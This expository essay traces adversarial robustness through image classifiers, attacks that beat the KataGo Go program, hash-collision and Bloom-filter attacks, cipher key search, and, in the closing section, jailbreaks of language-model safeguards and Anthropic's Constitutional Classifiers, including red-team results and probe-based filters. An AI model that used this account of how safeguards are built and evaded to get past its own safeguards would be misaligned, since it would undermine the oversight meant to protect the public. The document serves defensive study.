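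Repairs work against attacks that resemble the ones in training. When Zimmerli and colleagues retrained a model on pictures with colored shapes over them, the retraining also worked on new arrangements of shapes, but not on new colors. Adversarial training protects against changes up to a chosen size, and attackers have found errors using slightly larger changes. A review, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), reports that researchers usually test defenses against a limited range of attacks, which makes it hard to know how much protection a repair gives.

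Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which robustness on CIFAR-10 seemed to level off at around 90%, partly because some altered pictures fool people too. In those cases, the attacker has changed what the picture shows, so the classifier may not be wrong.

But robust classifiers still label images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images, each of which two of four robust classifiers labeled differently, for example as a lion and a race car. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because exactly one of the two classifiers matched each choice. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the images. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time,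 whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

Models that accept both text and pictures have a milder version of the same problem, even without an attacker. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions.

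On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the versions in a family. The best of them scored 92.4%, and the weakest of all 18 models scored below 20%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the best model as GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of the drop arises because a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right gets four in a row right only 89% of the time.

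The top five models could answer at least one question in every family, so they had the basic ability but didn't apply it reliably. Across all models, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Letting a model reason longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

The exam probably overstates how often the models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. But they did not choose the versions to defeat any particular model, so a user who kept rewording a question or changing a picture until the model failed would probably find failures in more of the families.

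## Go programs: superhuman play beaten by weak opponents

Image classifiers still misread pictures that people find easy, so their errors might disappear as the models improve. Go is a good test of this, because the best Go programs have played far better than people for years. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that beat one of these programs in more than 97% of games, even though it lost to amateurs.

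### An opponent that amateurs can beat

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one color form a group. A player captures a group by filling all the empty points next to it, which are called its liberties.

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest Go program that anyone could download. Its neural network, which learned by playing against itself, suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. Before each move, the program searches possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines.

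*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) used nearly the same method to train an attacker, a Go program that played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When the attacker looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies, so it needed a copy to query but had no access to the network's weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game to KataGo and learn slowly, so it started against an early, weak version. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one that searched more.

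The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after only 20 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one graphics processor, here a V100, running for a day). The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had moves to make outside its own secure territory. The attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games because the rule covered every instance of the flaw.

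Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against the repaired program, which was much harder to defend against. The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, usually by capturing the small group inside, but it misses them and loses the whole ring. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

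The attacker is otherwise a poor player that loses to amateurs, although KataGo beats professionals. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the ring attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help on a public Go server, where he won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the attack to beat several other leading Go programs.

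### Why one blunder costs so much

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, KataGo lost an average of 0.95 per game to this attacker. Its exploitability is therefore at least 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. The poker program Cepheus, by contrast, loses at most a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average.

Part of the difference is that one bad move can lose a whole game of Go, even after a hundred excellent ones. The ring is also large, so its capture usually decides the game. In a sample game on the project's web page *Positional adversarial training*, a later KataGo network lost by 128.5 points while using 65,536 visits of search per move. KataGo's own estimates also give little warning. Wang and colleagues found that it typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

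The attacker can also cause the same blunder in nearly every game. A KataGo developer, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later research on the attack, explained that rings are rare when the program plays itself, so it gets too little training on them. They are evidently rare in games against people too. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before them. Like the weak spots of image classifiers, the flaw hardly affected ordinary results, but someone who searched for it could find it.

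Finally, KataGo's network stays the same from one game to the next, so attackers can study it for as long as they like. Pelrine failed more than 20 times before he copied one later version of the attack, and he lost only time by failing. A burglar or a spy rarely gets that many tries. A program that learned from each suspicious defeat would be harder to study.

### Training on the known attack

The obvious fix is to train KataGo on more positions with rings. In December 2022, its developer set 0.08% of its training games to start from hand-made positions based on the attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring.

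According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the repaired network released in May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games without any search. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks, and it then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring, but built it slightly differently.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) attacked newer networks. A retrained ring attack won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the network from December 2023. They also found a new weakness, and the gift attack, which exploits it, won 91% of games at 512 visits. In certain positions, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It would normally take one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move, and a group that KataGo had effectively captured survives.

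The researchers reported both attacks, and in February 2024 the developer added positions from them to the training. By May, the retrained ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's from 91% to 0% over 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older attacker for 293 GPU-days. It learned to build a bigger ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits against the May network.

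Overall, they say, the attacker's win rate went from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the computation spent on the defense. The 92% must come from a setting with less search, because their best attack on these networks won 75% at 4,096 visits. The 8% matches the 1,448 GPU-days of retraining that separate the original attacker from the big-ring one, divided by the 18,412 GPU-days of KataGo's training between December 2022 and May 2024. But nearly all of that training was ordinary practice. If 0.3% of it went to games that started from hand-made positions, the defense itself took about 55 GPU-days, far less than the attack. So the 8% is good evidence that beating a program like KataGo takes much less computation than building one, but it doesn't show that attacks take less computation than repairs.

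### Nine rounds of attack and defense

The second defense that Tseng and colleagues tested was meant to find and repair attacks before outsiders could report them. They trained the 2022 version of KataGo against the original attacker until its results stopped improving. Then they trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated the cycle nine times. In each defensive round, 18% of the games were against the latest attacker and the rest were ordinary practice.

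At 256 visits, each new defender soon beat the attacker it had trained against more than 95% of the time, and it kept its defenses against earlier attackers. The attacking rounds took 5,114 GPU-days in total, about 18 times the 282 used for the defensive rounds. The final defender was somewhat weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

The ninth attacker, which the final defender had never played, won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits. Training this attacker, including all the earlier rounds, took 26% as much compute as training the defender. The last round alone took 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4% of the defender's compute. But the attacker had trained against every earlier version of the defender, which an outsider could not normally do.

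Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers with access only to the final version of the defender, to imitate an outsider. One won 81% of games at 512 visits after using 5% as much computation as the defender, and the other won 91% after using 9%. Both still captured rings. The first left many of its own stones open to immediate capture, and the second passed on its first few moves, for unclear reasons.

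A person who can defend against one of these rings can almost certainly defend against the others, but KataGo seems to learn them more or less one at a time. The KataGo developer's comment lists some of the ways the rings can differ, such as their size, the number of liberties on each group, and whether the group inside can survive. These features combine into an enormous number of cases. He thinks any one attacker probably finds one or two of the weaknesses more or less by chance and sticks to them because they work, so fixing those leaves the rest open.

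### A different kind of network

KataGo and most other strong Go programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighboring points on the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid the problem.

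Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of this kind from scratch in 563 GPU-days. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimated that it was superhuman at 65,536 visits. At that setting, it lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring attack. Even the original attacker, which had never played against such a network, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The retraining took 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters as many as the program's own training, though the program had been trained relatively little. As it trained and grew stronger, it became more vulnerable to the original attacker, and so did a small convolutional network they trained for comparison.

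This makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone cause the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has given a more hopeful result, though on a weaker test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained the network on human games. Using positions from 24 of the original attacker's games, they estimated that the attack would succeed 24% of the time, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network. But these were old games, and KataGo's repaired networks also did well against old attacks before losing to a newly trained one.

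### More search at play time

A defender can also search more before each move, without changing the network. This helps against every attack the researchers tested, but by very different amounts. The table shows attackers' win rates at three levels of search by the defender. Dashes mark settings without an exact published figure.

| Defense | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
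| None (2022) | Original ring | – | 97% | – |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Retrained ring | – | 65% | 27% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Bigger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Outsider that leaves stones open to capture | 81% | 4% | – |
| Nine rounds | Outsider that passes at the start | 91% | 5% | – |
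| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | – | – | 78% |

Eight times as much search almost eliminated the two outsiders' wins, but 16 times as much only reduced the ninth attacker's win rate from 59% to 42%. The undefended KataGo of 2022 gained even less from extra search. Wang and colleagues let it search 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, and it still lost 36 of 50 games.

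Search works best when the punishment follows soon after the mistake. The KataGo developer describes the gift attack as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, so a modest search can overcome it. With a ring, the fatal mistake can come long before the capture. In one game described in *Iterated adversarial training*, the ninth attacker finished surrounding the ring on move 193 and captured it on move 231. An attacker can lengthen the delay by giving its own surrounding groups plenty of liberties. But the delay doesn't explain why the two outsiders failed at 4,096 visits while other ring attacks succeeded. Tseng and colleagues offer several guesses, including the amount of training and each attacker's starting point, but none fits every case.

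More search by the defender also increases the computation needed to train an attacker, because the defender's moves must be computed in every practice game. One of the outsiders needed slightly more than four times the computation to reach a similar win rate against four times as much search. But the ninth attacker won 42% of games against 65,536 visits after practicing against no more than 512. A defender therefore can't assume that an attacker has to train against as much search as it will face.

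### Whether the attacks are getting more expensive

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favors attackers. They also note that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, which suggests that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe. Their arms race was slow mainly because each new attack took a long time to find. A method that found varied attacks with a tenth of the compute would let a defender run many more rounds, although attackers could presumably use it too.

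*Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that new attacks took more computation to find than the attack on the undefended KataGo. That is true for an attacker who starts from scratch. The original attacker took 2,223 GPU-days in total, while the big-ring attacker took 3,671 and had a lower win rate. But an attacker who keeps the earlier programs only has to retrain them. Retraining took 1,155 GPU-days for a 47% win rate against the May 2023 network, 1,098 for 65% against the December 2023 network, and 293 for 75% against the May 2024 network, all at 4,096 visits. These figures give little sign that two rounds of repairs had made KataGo harder to beat. They don't prove that it was getting easier to beat, since the researchers also improved their training settings and the last two attackers both built on the first.

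A smaller game may be easier to defend. None of the attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained could make its trick work on boards smaller than 11 by 11, but their training was mostly on large boards. KataGo's developer regards 8-by-8 Go as tentatively solved. On a board that small, a program may be able to play almost perfectly, much as Cepheus does in limit poker, and leave an attacker very few mistakes to exploit.

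Nobody appears to have published a test of a newly trained attacker against KataGo's networks from 2025 or 2026. The most recent network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. In the same month, KataGo's training site released the first of a larger series of networks, which was expected to be by far the strongest yet for a given number of visits. The researchers left that series out because their software would have needed more work to run it. Further training may since have made the ring attack impractical, or a few hundred GPU-days may still be enough to make it work again.

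## Hash tables and ciphers: flaws that exist but cannot be found in time

A few hundred GPU-days of training were enough to find a new way to beat KataGo. A cipher also has a remaining flaw, because anyone who guesses the key can read everything. But if the cipher is sound, trying all the keys would take far longer than the universe has existed. Programmers use a similar idea to protect algorithms that are fast on ordinary inputs and slow on a few bad ones. They leave the bad inputs in place but keep attackers from learning which ones they are.

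### Inputs that slow a server down

A hash table stores items so that a program can find them quickly by name, such as customer records by email address. It has a row of numbered buckets, and a hash function turns each name into an arbitrary-looking number that determines the item's bucket. To find an item, the program repeats the calculation and looks only in that bucket. If there are about as many buckets as items, most buckets hold very few items, so a lookup takes only a few steps however large the table is.

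Two names collide if they land in the same bucket. Before adding a name, the program usually checks for duplicates by comparing it with every name already in its bucket. If *n* names all land in one bucket, the second needs one comparison, the third needs two, and so on, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which grows as *n*². With *b* buckets, the chance that *n* random names all land in the same one is (1/*b*)^(*n*−1), so this almost never happens by accident.

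Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed that an attacker can easily make many names collide. They looked for eight-letter strings that the hash function of the programming language Perl turned into zero. The function starts at zero and works through a name from left to right, so each such string returns it to its starting state, and any sequence of them also gives zero. They found 46 of these strings in half an hour on a slow PC. Joining three at a time gives 46³, or 97,336, names that all collide.

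These names take up only about 2.3 megabytes, but storing them requires about 4.7 billion comparisons. Perl took almost two hours to load a list whose entries collided under its own hash function, but two seconds to load a list designed to attack a different version of Perl.

A denial-of-service attack keeps a system too busy to do its job. Crosby and Wallach also tried one on Bro, a program that watches a network for intruders. They sent data more slowly than a dial-up modem would, and within six minutes Bro was missing up to 71% of the traffic. An intruder could therefore have disabled much of the monitoring before doing anything else. Attacks on other programs did much less harm. Squid, which stores copies of web pages, took only 1.7 milliseconds longer per request.

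The problem was still widespread eight years later, in 2011. *Efficiently Generating Python Hash Collisions* (Holmes, 2019) recounts how Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde demonstrated the attack that year against web servers, which often put data from visitors' requests straight into hash tables.

One defense is to limit the damage collisions can do. Daniel Bernstein had already written a program for looking up internet addresses that stops searching a bucket after 100 entries and treats the item as missing. An attacker can still cause collisions, but each lookup takes at most 100 comparisons.

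### A secret key in the hash function

A more general repair, proposed by Aumasson and Bernstein (2012) in *SipHash*, is to use a hash function that takes a secret key as well as the name. The program picks a random 128-bit key when it starts and uses it in every calculation, so a name still goes to the same bucket each time and the table works as before. Hashing 16 bytes took 140 processor cycles, or about 40 billionths of a second. Python, Rust and other languages later adopted versions of SipHash.

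A hash table with a secret key has as many bad inputs as one without. There are about 9 × 10³³ strings of 24 lower-case letters, so in a table with 131,072 buckets, about 7 × 10²⁸ of them share each bucket. But an attacker who doesn't know the key has to guess which ones share a bucket. If 97,336 names spread out at random over the buckets, the program makes about 36,000 comparisons, instead of the 4.7 billion it would make if they all landed in the same one.

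The secret has to change which names collide. Bro's hash function combined pieces of its input with XOR, a simple bit-by-bit operation. If a programmer also XORed a secret number into the result, every name would get a new number, but names that collided before would still collide. SipHash avoids this because it is designed as a pseudorandom function, which means that no one without the key can feasibly tell its outputs from random numbers.

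A strong function without a secret isn't enough either. Squid used the cryptographic hash function MD5 but kept only 13 bits of the result, so an attacker needed about 8,000 offline tries to find each colliding web address. Squid normally also included a counter that outsiders could not easily predict, but Crosby and Wallach found that a single network packet could make Squid omit it.

If an attacker learns something about the key, restarting the program with a new key makes that knowledge useless, whereas KataGo's attackers could keep studying the same network.

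### Bloom filters and one-way functions

A Bloom filter is a compact way to test whether an item belongs to a set. Suppose a website has a million registered usernames on disk, and its developers want to avoid a slow disk search when somebody asks for a name that doesn't exist. They set aside 9.6 million bits of memory, all zero at first. For each registered name, seven hash functions each pick a position, and the site sets those bits to one.

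To check a name, the site looks at its seven positions. If any of them is zero, the name is certainly not registered. If all seven are ones, the name is probably registered, but other names may have set those bits. About 52% of the bits end up as ones, so an unregistered name passes by chance with probability 0.52⁷, or about 1%. Each such false positive causes one needless disk search.

Usernames are often public, and so are the standard hash functions, so an attacker can build a copy of the filter and test names on it. Finding a false positive takes about 100 tries on average. If the attacker collects 1,000 of them and sends only those, every request causes a disk search, compared with about 1 in 100 for ordinary mistyped names. The site could reduce its false-positive rate to one in a million by using three times as much memory. The attacker would then need about a million tries to find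 each false positive, but those would still take only about a second of computing.

A secret key helps here too. If the site passes every name through a keyed pseudorandom function before using the filter, the attacker can no longer search offline. But the attacker can still ask the live site about many names and learn from the answers, for instance by timing them. Naor and Yogev (2014) proved in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* that filters resistant to such attackers exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

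A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. "Hard to reverse" means any efficient algorithm that receives *f*(*x*) for a random *n*-bit input *x* has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A chance is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/*n*^*c* for every fixed *c*. For example, 2^(−*n*) is negligible, but 1/*n*¹⁰ is not.

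In Naor and Yogev's test, the attacker chooses *n* items for the filter to store, then asks about up to *t* others, using each answer to choose the next question. The attacker then names a new item, neither stored nor already asked about. The filter is (*n*, *t*, ε)-resilient if, for every efficient attacker, this item is a false positive with probability at most ε. If one-way functions do not exist, no filter that uses *m* bits and saves a worthwhile amount of memory is resilient for any constant ε below 1 once *t* is of order *m*/ε₀², where ε₀ is the lowest error rate a filter of that size can have.

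In the proof, the attacker uses the filter's answers to reconstruct it. After enough questions, any internal state that agrees with all the answers so far will also predict most new ones. The attacker finds such a state, then picks a new item that it would accept. Finding the state means working backward from the answers to the secret that produced them, which is easy if one-way functions don't exist. If they do exist, cryptographers can use them to build a pseudorandom function, and the keyed filter is then safe in this sense.

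The guarantee applies only to items the attacker has not already checked. An attacker who has checked 100 names against the live site will usually have found a false positive and can send it repeatedly. The site therefore also has to store its false positives or change its key occasionally.

### What a 128-bit key leaves to chance

A cipher uses a key to turn a message into text that nobody can read without the key. Cryptographers measure an attack by its advantage, which is how much better the attacker does than by guessing. In a standard test, the attacker chooses two messages, receives one of them encrypted, and has to identify which. Guessing is right half the time, so an attacker who is right 50.1% of the time has an advantage of 0.001. A cipher passes if every efficient attacker has at most a negligible advantage.

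This definition allows a small gap because an attacker can always guess a fixed-length key at random. For a 128-bit key, one guess is right with probability 1/2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A longer key lowers this probability but cannot make it zero.

At 10¹⁸ guesses a second, trying all the keys would take

2¹²⁸ / 10¹⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds,

or about 10¹³ years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A whole year of guessing at that rate succeeds with a probability of about one in 11 trillion. If the key protected a trillion dollars, the expected loss would be about nine cents, much less than the attacker's electricity bill.

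An attacker who will accept anyone's key succeeds sooner. Suppose ten billion people encrypt the same known message under different keys. Each guess then tests all ten billion keys at once, and the average wait for the first success falls to about 1,000 years. Anderson's attacker Paddy had the same advantage because any of a million bugs would do. Many systems prevent this by adding a random number to each message, or they use 256-bit keys.

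A sound cipher therefore has a gap that an opponent cannot exploit in practice. The attacker can search for the key privately for as long as he likes, and finding it would reveal everything, but the search has almost no chance of succeeding. Lengthening the key also adds protection for unusually little extra work. The widely used cipher AES scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, so about 40% more work for the defender makes the search for the key 3.4 × 10³⁸ times as long. More software testing, by contrast, helps the defender only slowly.

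### Hard problems that nobody has proved hard

These search times assume that an attacker can't do much better than trying keys one by one, and nobody has proved this for AES or any other practical cipher with a short key. A proof that one-way functions exist would also show that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, which would settle one of the most famous open questions in computer science.

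The reverse isn't known to be true. A problem can be NP-hard because of its hardest cases and still be easy in most others. A cipher needs nearly every random key to be hard to find, so cryptographers need average-case hardness.

Pebblebed, an investment firm, argues more confidently in its essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that hard problems limit every computer program, however intelligent, and that people could use such problems to build barriers around AI, as cryptographers do against attackers. According to the essay, serious people are mostly not worried that strong AI will make cryptography obsolete. But the essay illustrates hardness mainly with NP-hard problems, and the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves, long the main public-key systems, are not known to be NP-hard. Even a proof that NP-hard problems are intractable would not rule out a clever attack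 on those systems.

### What AI found in 2026

Security estimates changed in 2026. Cryptographers measure a system's strength in bits. A strength of 128 bits means the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and each bit lost halves that number.

| System | In use? | AI-found attack | Effect on estimated security |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | No | Faster recovery of the secret key | From 128 bits to at most 108, possibly 81 |
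| AES-128 | Yes | Works on 7 of its 10 rounds | None |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Yes | Needs a quantum computer and far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations | None |
| Undisclosed, probably 256-bit elliptic curves | Yes | Undisclosed | Probably lower, but no public figure |

HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was a candidate for a new US standard when Anthropic's researchers used an AI model to find a much better attack, as described in the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The estimates in the table come from Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026). At 10¹⁸ steps a second, 2¹⁰⁸ steps would take 10 million years, but 2⁸¹ would take only 28 days, so the uncertainty matters. Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, and the attack does not carry over to a related scheme called Falcon, as Green noted in *some notes about anthropics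 new results* (2026). According to the security company Keyfactor, HAWK is no longer being considered for the standard.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are standards meant to resist future quantum computers. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers assessed a new attack on the mathematics behind them. The panel found that the attack matters mainly in theory. It shows that if designers enlarged the standards in a particular way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed. At the sizes people use, the attack needs far more computation than older attacks, which are already infeasible. The panel expects the attack to improve, but doesn't know whether improvements will ever reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

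A more extreme example came in October, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how fast the work of solving certain logic problems must grow. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm still tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A theoretical break can therefore have no effect on any real system. Conversely, a proof that an attacker's advantage is negligible applies to sufficiently long keys, and may not show that 128 bits is long enough.

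The last row of the table is the most serious. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company had found flaws in cryptographic systems now used on the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics itself, and the companies are keeping their methods secret. Three days earlier, US officials had said that the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

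Neither the companies nor the officials named the affected systems. A US government list of algorithms to look for included 256-bit elliptic curves but left out larger curves and RSA. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from this that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Websites and browsers use such curves to agree on keys and prove their identity, and the best published attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about P-256, one of the most common curves, but notes that no public paper shows how much weaker it is.

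Ciphers like AES may be safer, because they don't need the neat mathematical structure that public-key systems rely on. Aumasson argued in July that the designers of these ciphers deliberately remove any pattern an attacker could use, and that decades of attacks have mostly broken only weakened versions. Nothing made public since contradicts that. He was also confident that language models would not break any established scheme, which looks doubtful if Valsorda is right.

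Replacing a weak algorithm repairs only part of the damage. Valsorda recommends combining ML-KEM with an elliptic curve when agreeing on keys, so that an attacker has to break both. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, usually in such a combination. But an attacker who recorded older messages can keep them until an attack becomes practical. With signatures, a system stays vulnerable as long as it trusts even one old key of the weak type. This is a weakest-link contest, and defenders will probably need years to replace those keys everywhere.

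### Ways around the cipher

An attacker who can't find the key by searching can look for a mistake in the program that uses it. Before it attacked HAWK, Anthropic's model had found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption. Programming errors caused these vulnerabilities, but the algorithms were sound.

Designers also make mistakes when they build something more complicated on a hard problem. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions. One was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, which should fix a message before anyone else sees it. The agents found that a sender could open it to reveal any message without solving the underlying hard problem.

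People are often an easier target than either. Most data breaches come from human error, according to IBM figures that Paoletto (2026) cites in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. If somebody protects a file with one of the billion most common passwords, and the program simply turns it into a 128-bit key, an attacker has only a billion keys to try. At 10¹⁸ guesses a second, trying them all takes a billionth of a second. An ordinary computer making a million guesses a second would take about 17 minutes.

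## Language-model safeguards: repairing defenses against an open-ended set of attacks

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are much easier to attack than a sound cipher, which is safe because finding the key would take far too long. Many different inputs get past a model's safeguards, and expert testers have often found one within hours. Developers can repair each reported weakness, but nobody can list all the inputs that might work.

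### What the safeguards do

Language models learn from large amounts of text, some of which would help a person make weapons or break into computers. Developers use refusal training to teach a model to turn down harmful requests. Many also add filters, usually separate, smaller models. An input filter checks the user's prompt, and an output filter checks the model's answer. Companies can also ban people who keep trying to get around these defenses.

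A jailbreak is a way of writing prompts that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests about a subject, such as biological weapons, so it leaves the model largely without safeguards.

Testing every input is impossible. Even with only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, notes that some models accept a library shelf's worth of text in one prompt, and that Earth doesn't have enough resources to try every possibility. Forbidden prompts also have no maximum length, because adding harmless words to one makes a longer one. A filter can't judge prompts by their words alone, because a question about how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student or a thief.

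### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built from a written list of rules, called a constitution. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of household chemicals and forbid help with buying restricted ones. A language model without refusal training wrote sample questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers then varied these samples, for instance by translating and rewording them, and trained an input filter and an output filter on the results. While the protected model writes an answer, the output filter keeps estimating how likely the whole answer is to be harmful and stops it if the estimate gets too high.

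The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. By a stricter standard of detail, the most successful tester got answers to six.

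Those six answers are less useful than they sound, because a complicated project needs many correct answers. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps has about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. An attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't have this problem.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, so the team built a more practical version to protect against chemical-weapons requests. They tested it on 5,681 attacks of kinds left out of the training. The model blocked 14% of these attacks without the filters and more than 95% with them. The filters raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one conversation in 260, and increased computation by 23.7%.

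These results are strong, but they come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that refused nearly half of all requests, but they did not spend that long attacking the version that customers could have used.

### The 2026 successor

The first filters checked the question and the answer separately, so they could miss harm that was clear only from the two together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the input filter with one that reads the answer alongside the question. This took 50% more computation, so they then screened traffic with a lighter check before using one that needs more computation. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal calculations as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter, and their combined score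 determines whether the answer is stopped.

Outside testers attacked each version, this time with eight questions. In the table, an attack counts as a serious flaw if it got at least half the normal detail on more than five questions, and as universal if it did so on all eight. Computation figures are relative to the first system.

| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Computation | Ordinary traffic refused |
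|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The universal jailbreaks against the first system took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one against the second took 100 hours. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the only serious flaw they found took 30 hours.

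The savings in computation are clear, but the evidence for better protection is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious flaws and 1.1 universal jailbreaks. Even at that rate, there would be about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious flaw and about a 32% chance of finding no universal jailbreak. The three later systems together had eight serious flaws, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate, and that difference is harder to attribute to chance. But the filters protected different models, and the team changed some of the questions and payments between rounds.

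A zero in the table also depends on who tested the system. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses attacks prepared in advance, so it can give a very different impression of a defense than a test with adaptive attackers. The practical filters of 2025 stopped more than 95% of fixed attacks, yet people who could keep trying found four universal jailbreaks against a system of the same basic design. In another fixed test, on about 7,000 saved attempts, Cunningham and colleagues' probe, used on its own, let through only about 1.4%. A developer can't infer from that percentage how long a determined person would need to get through.

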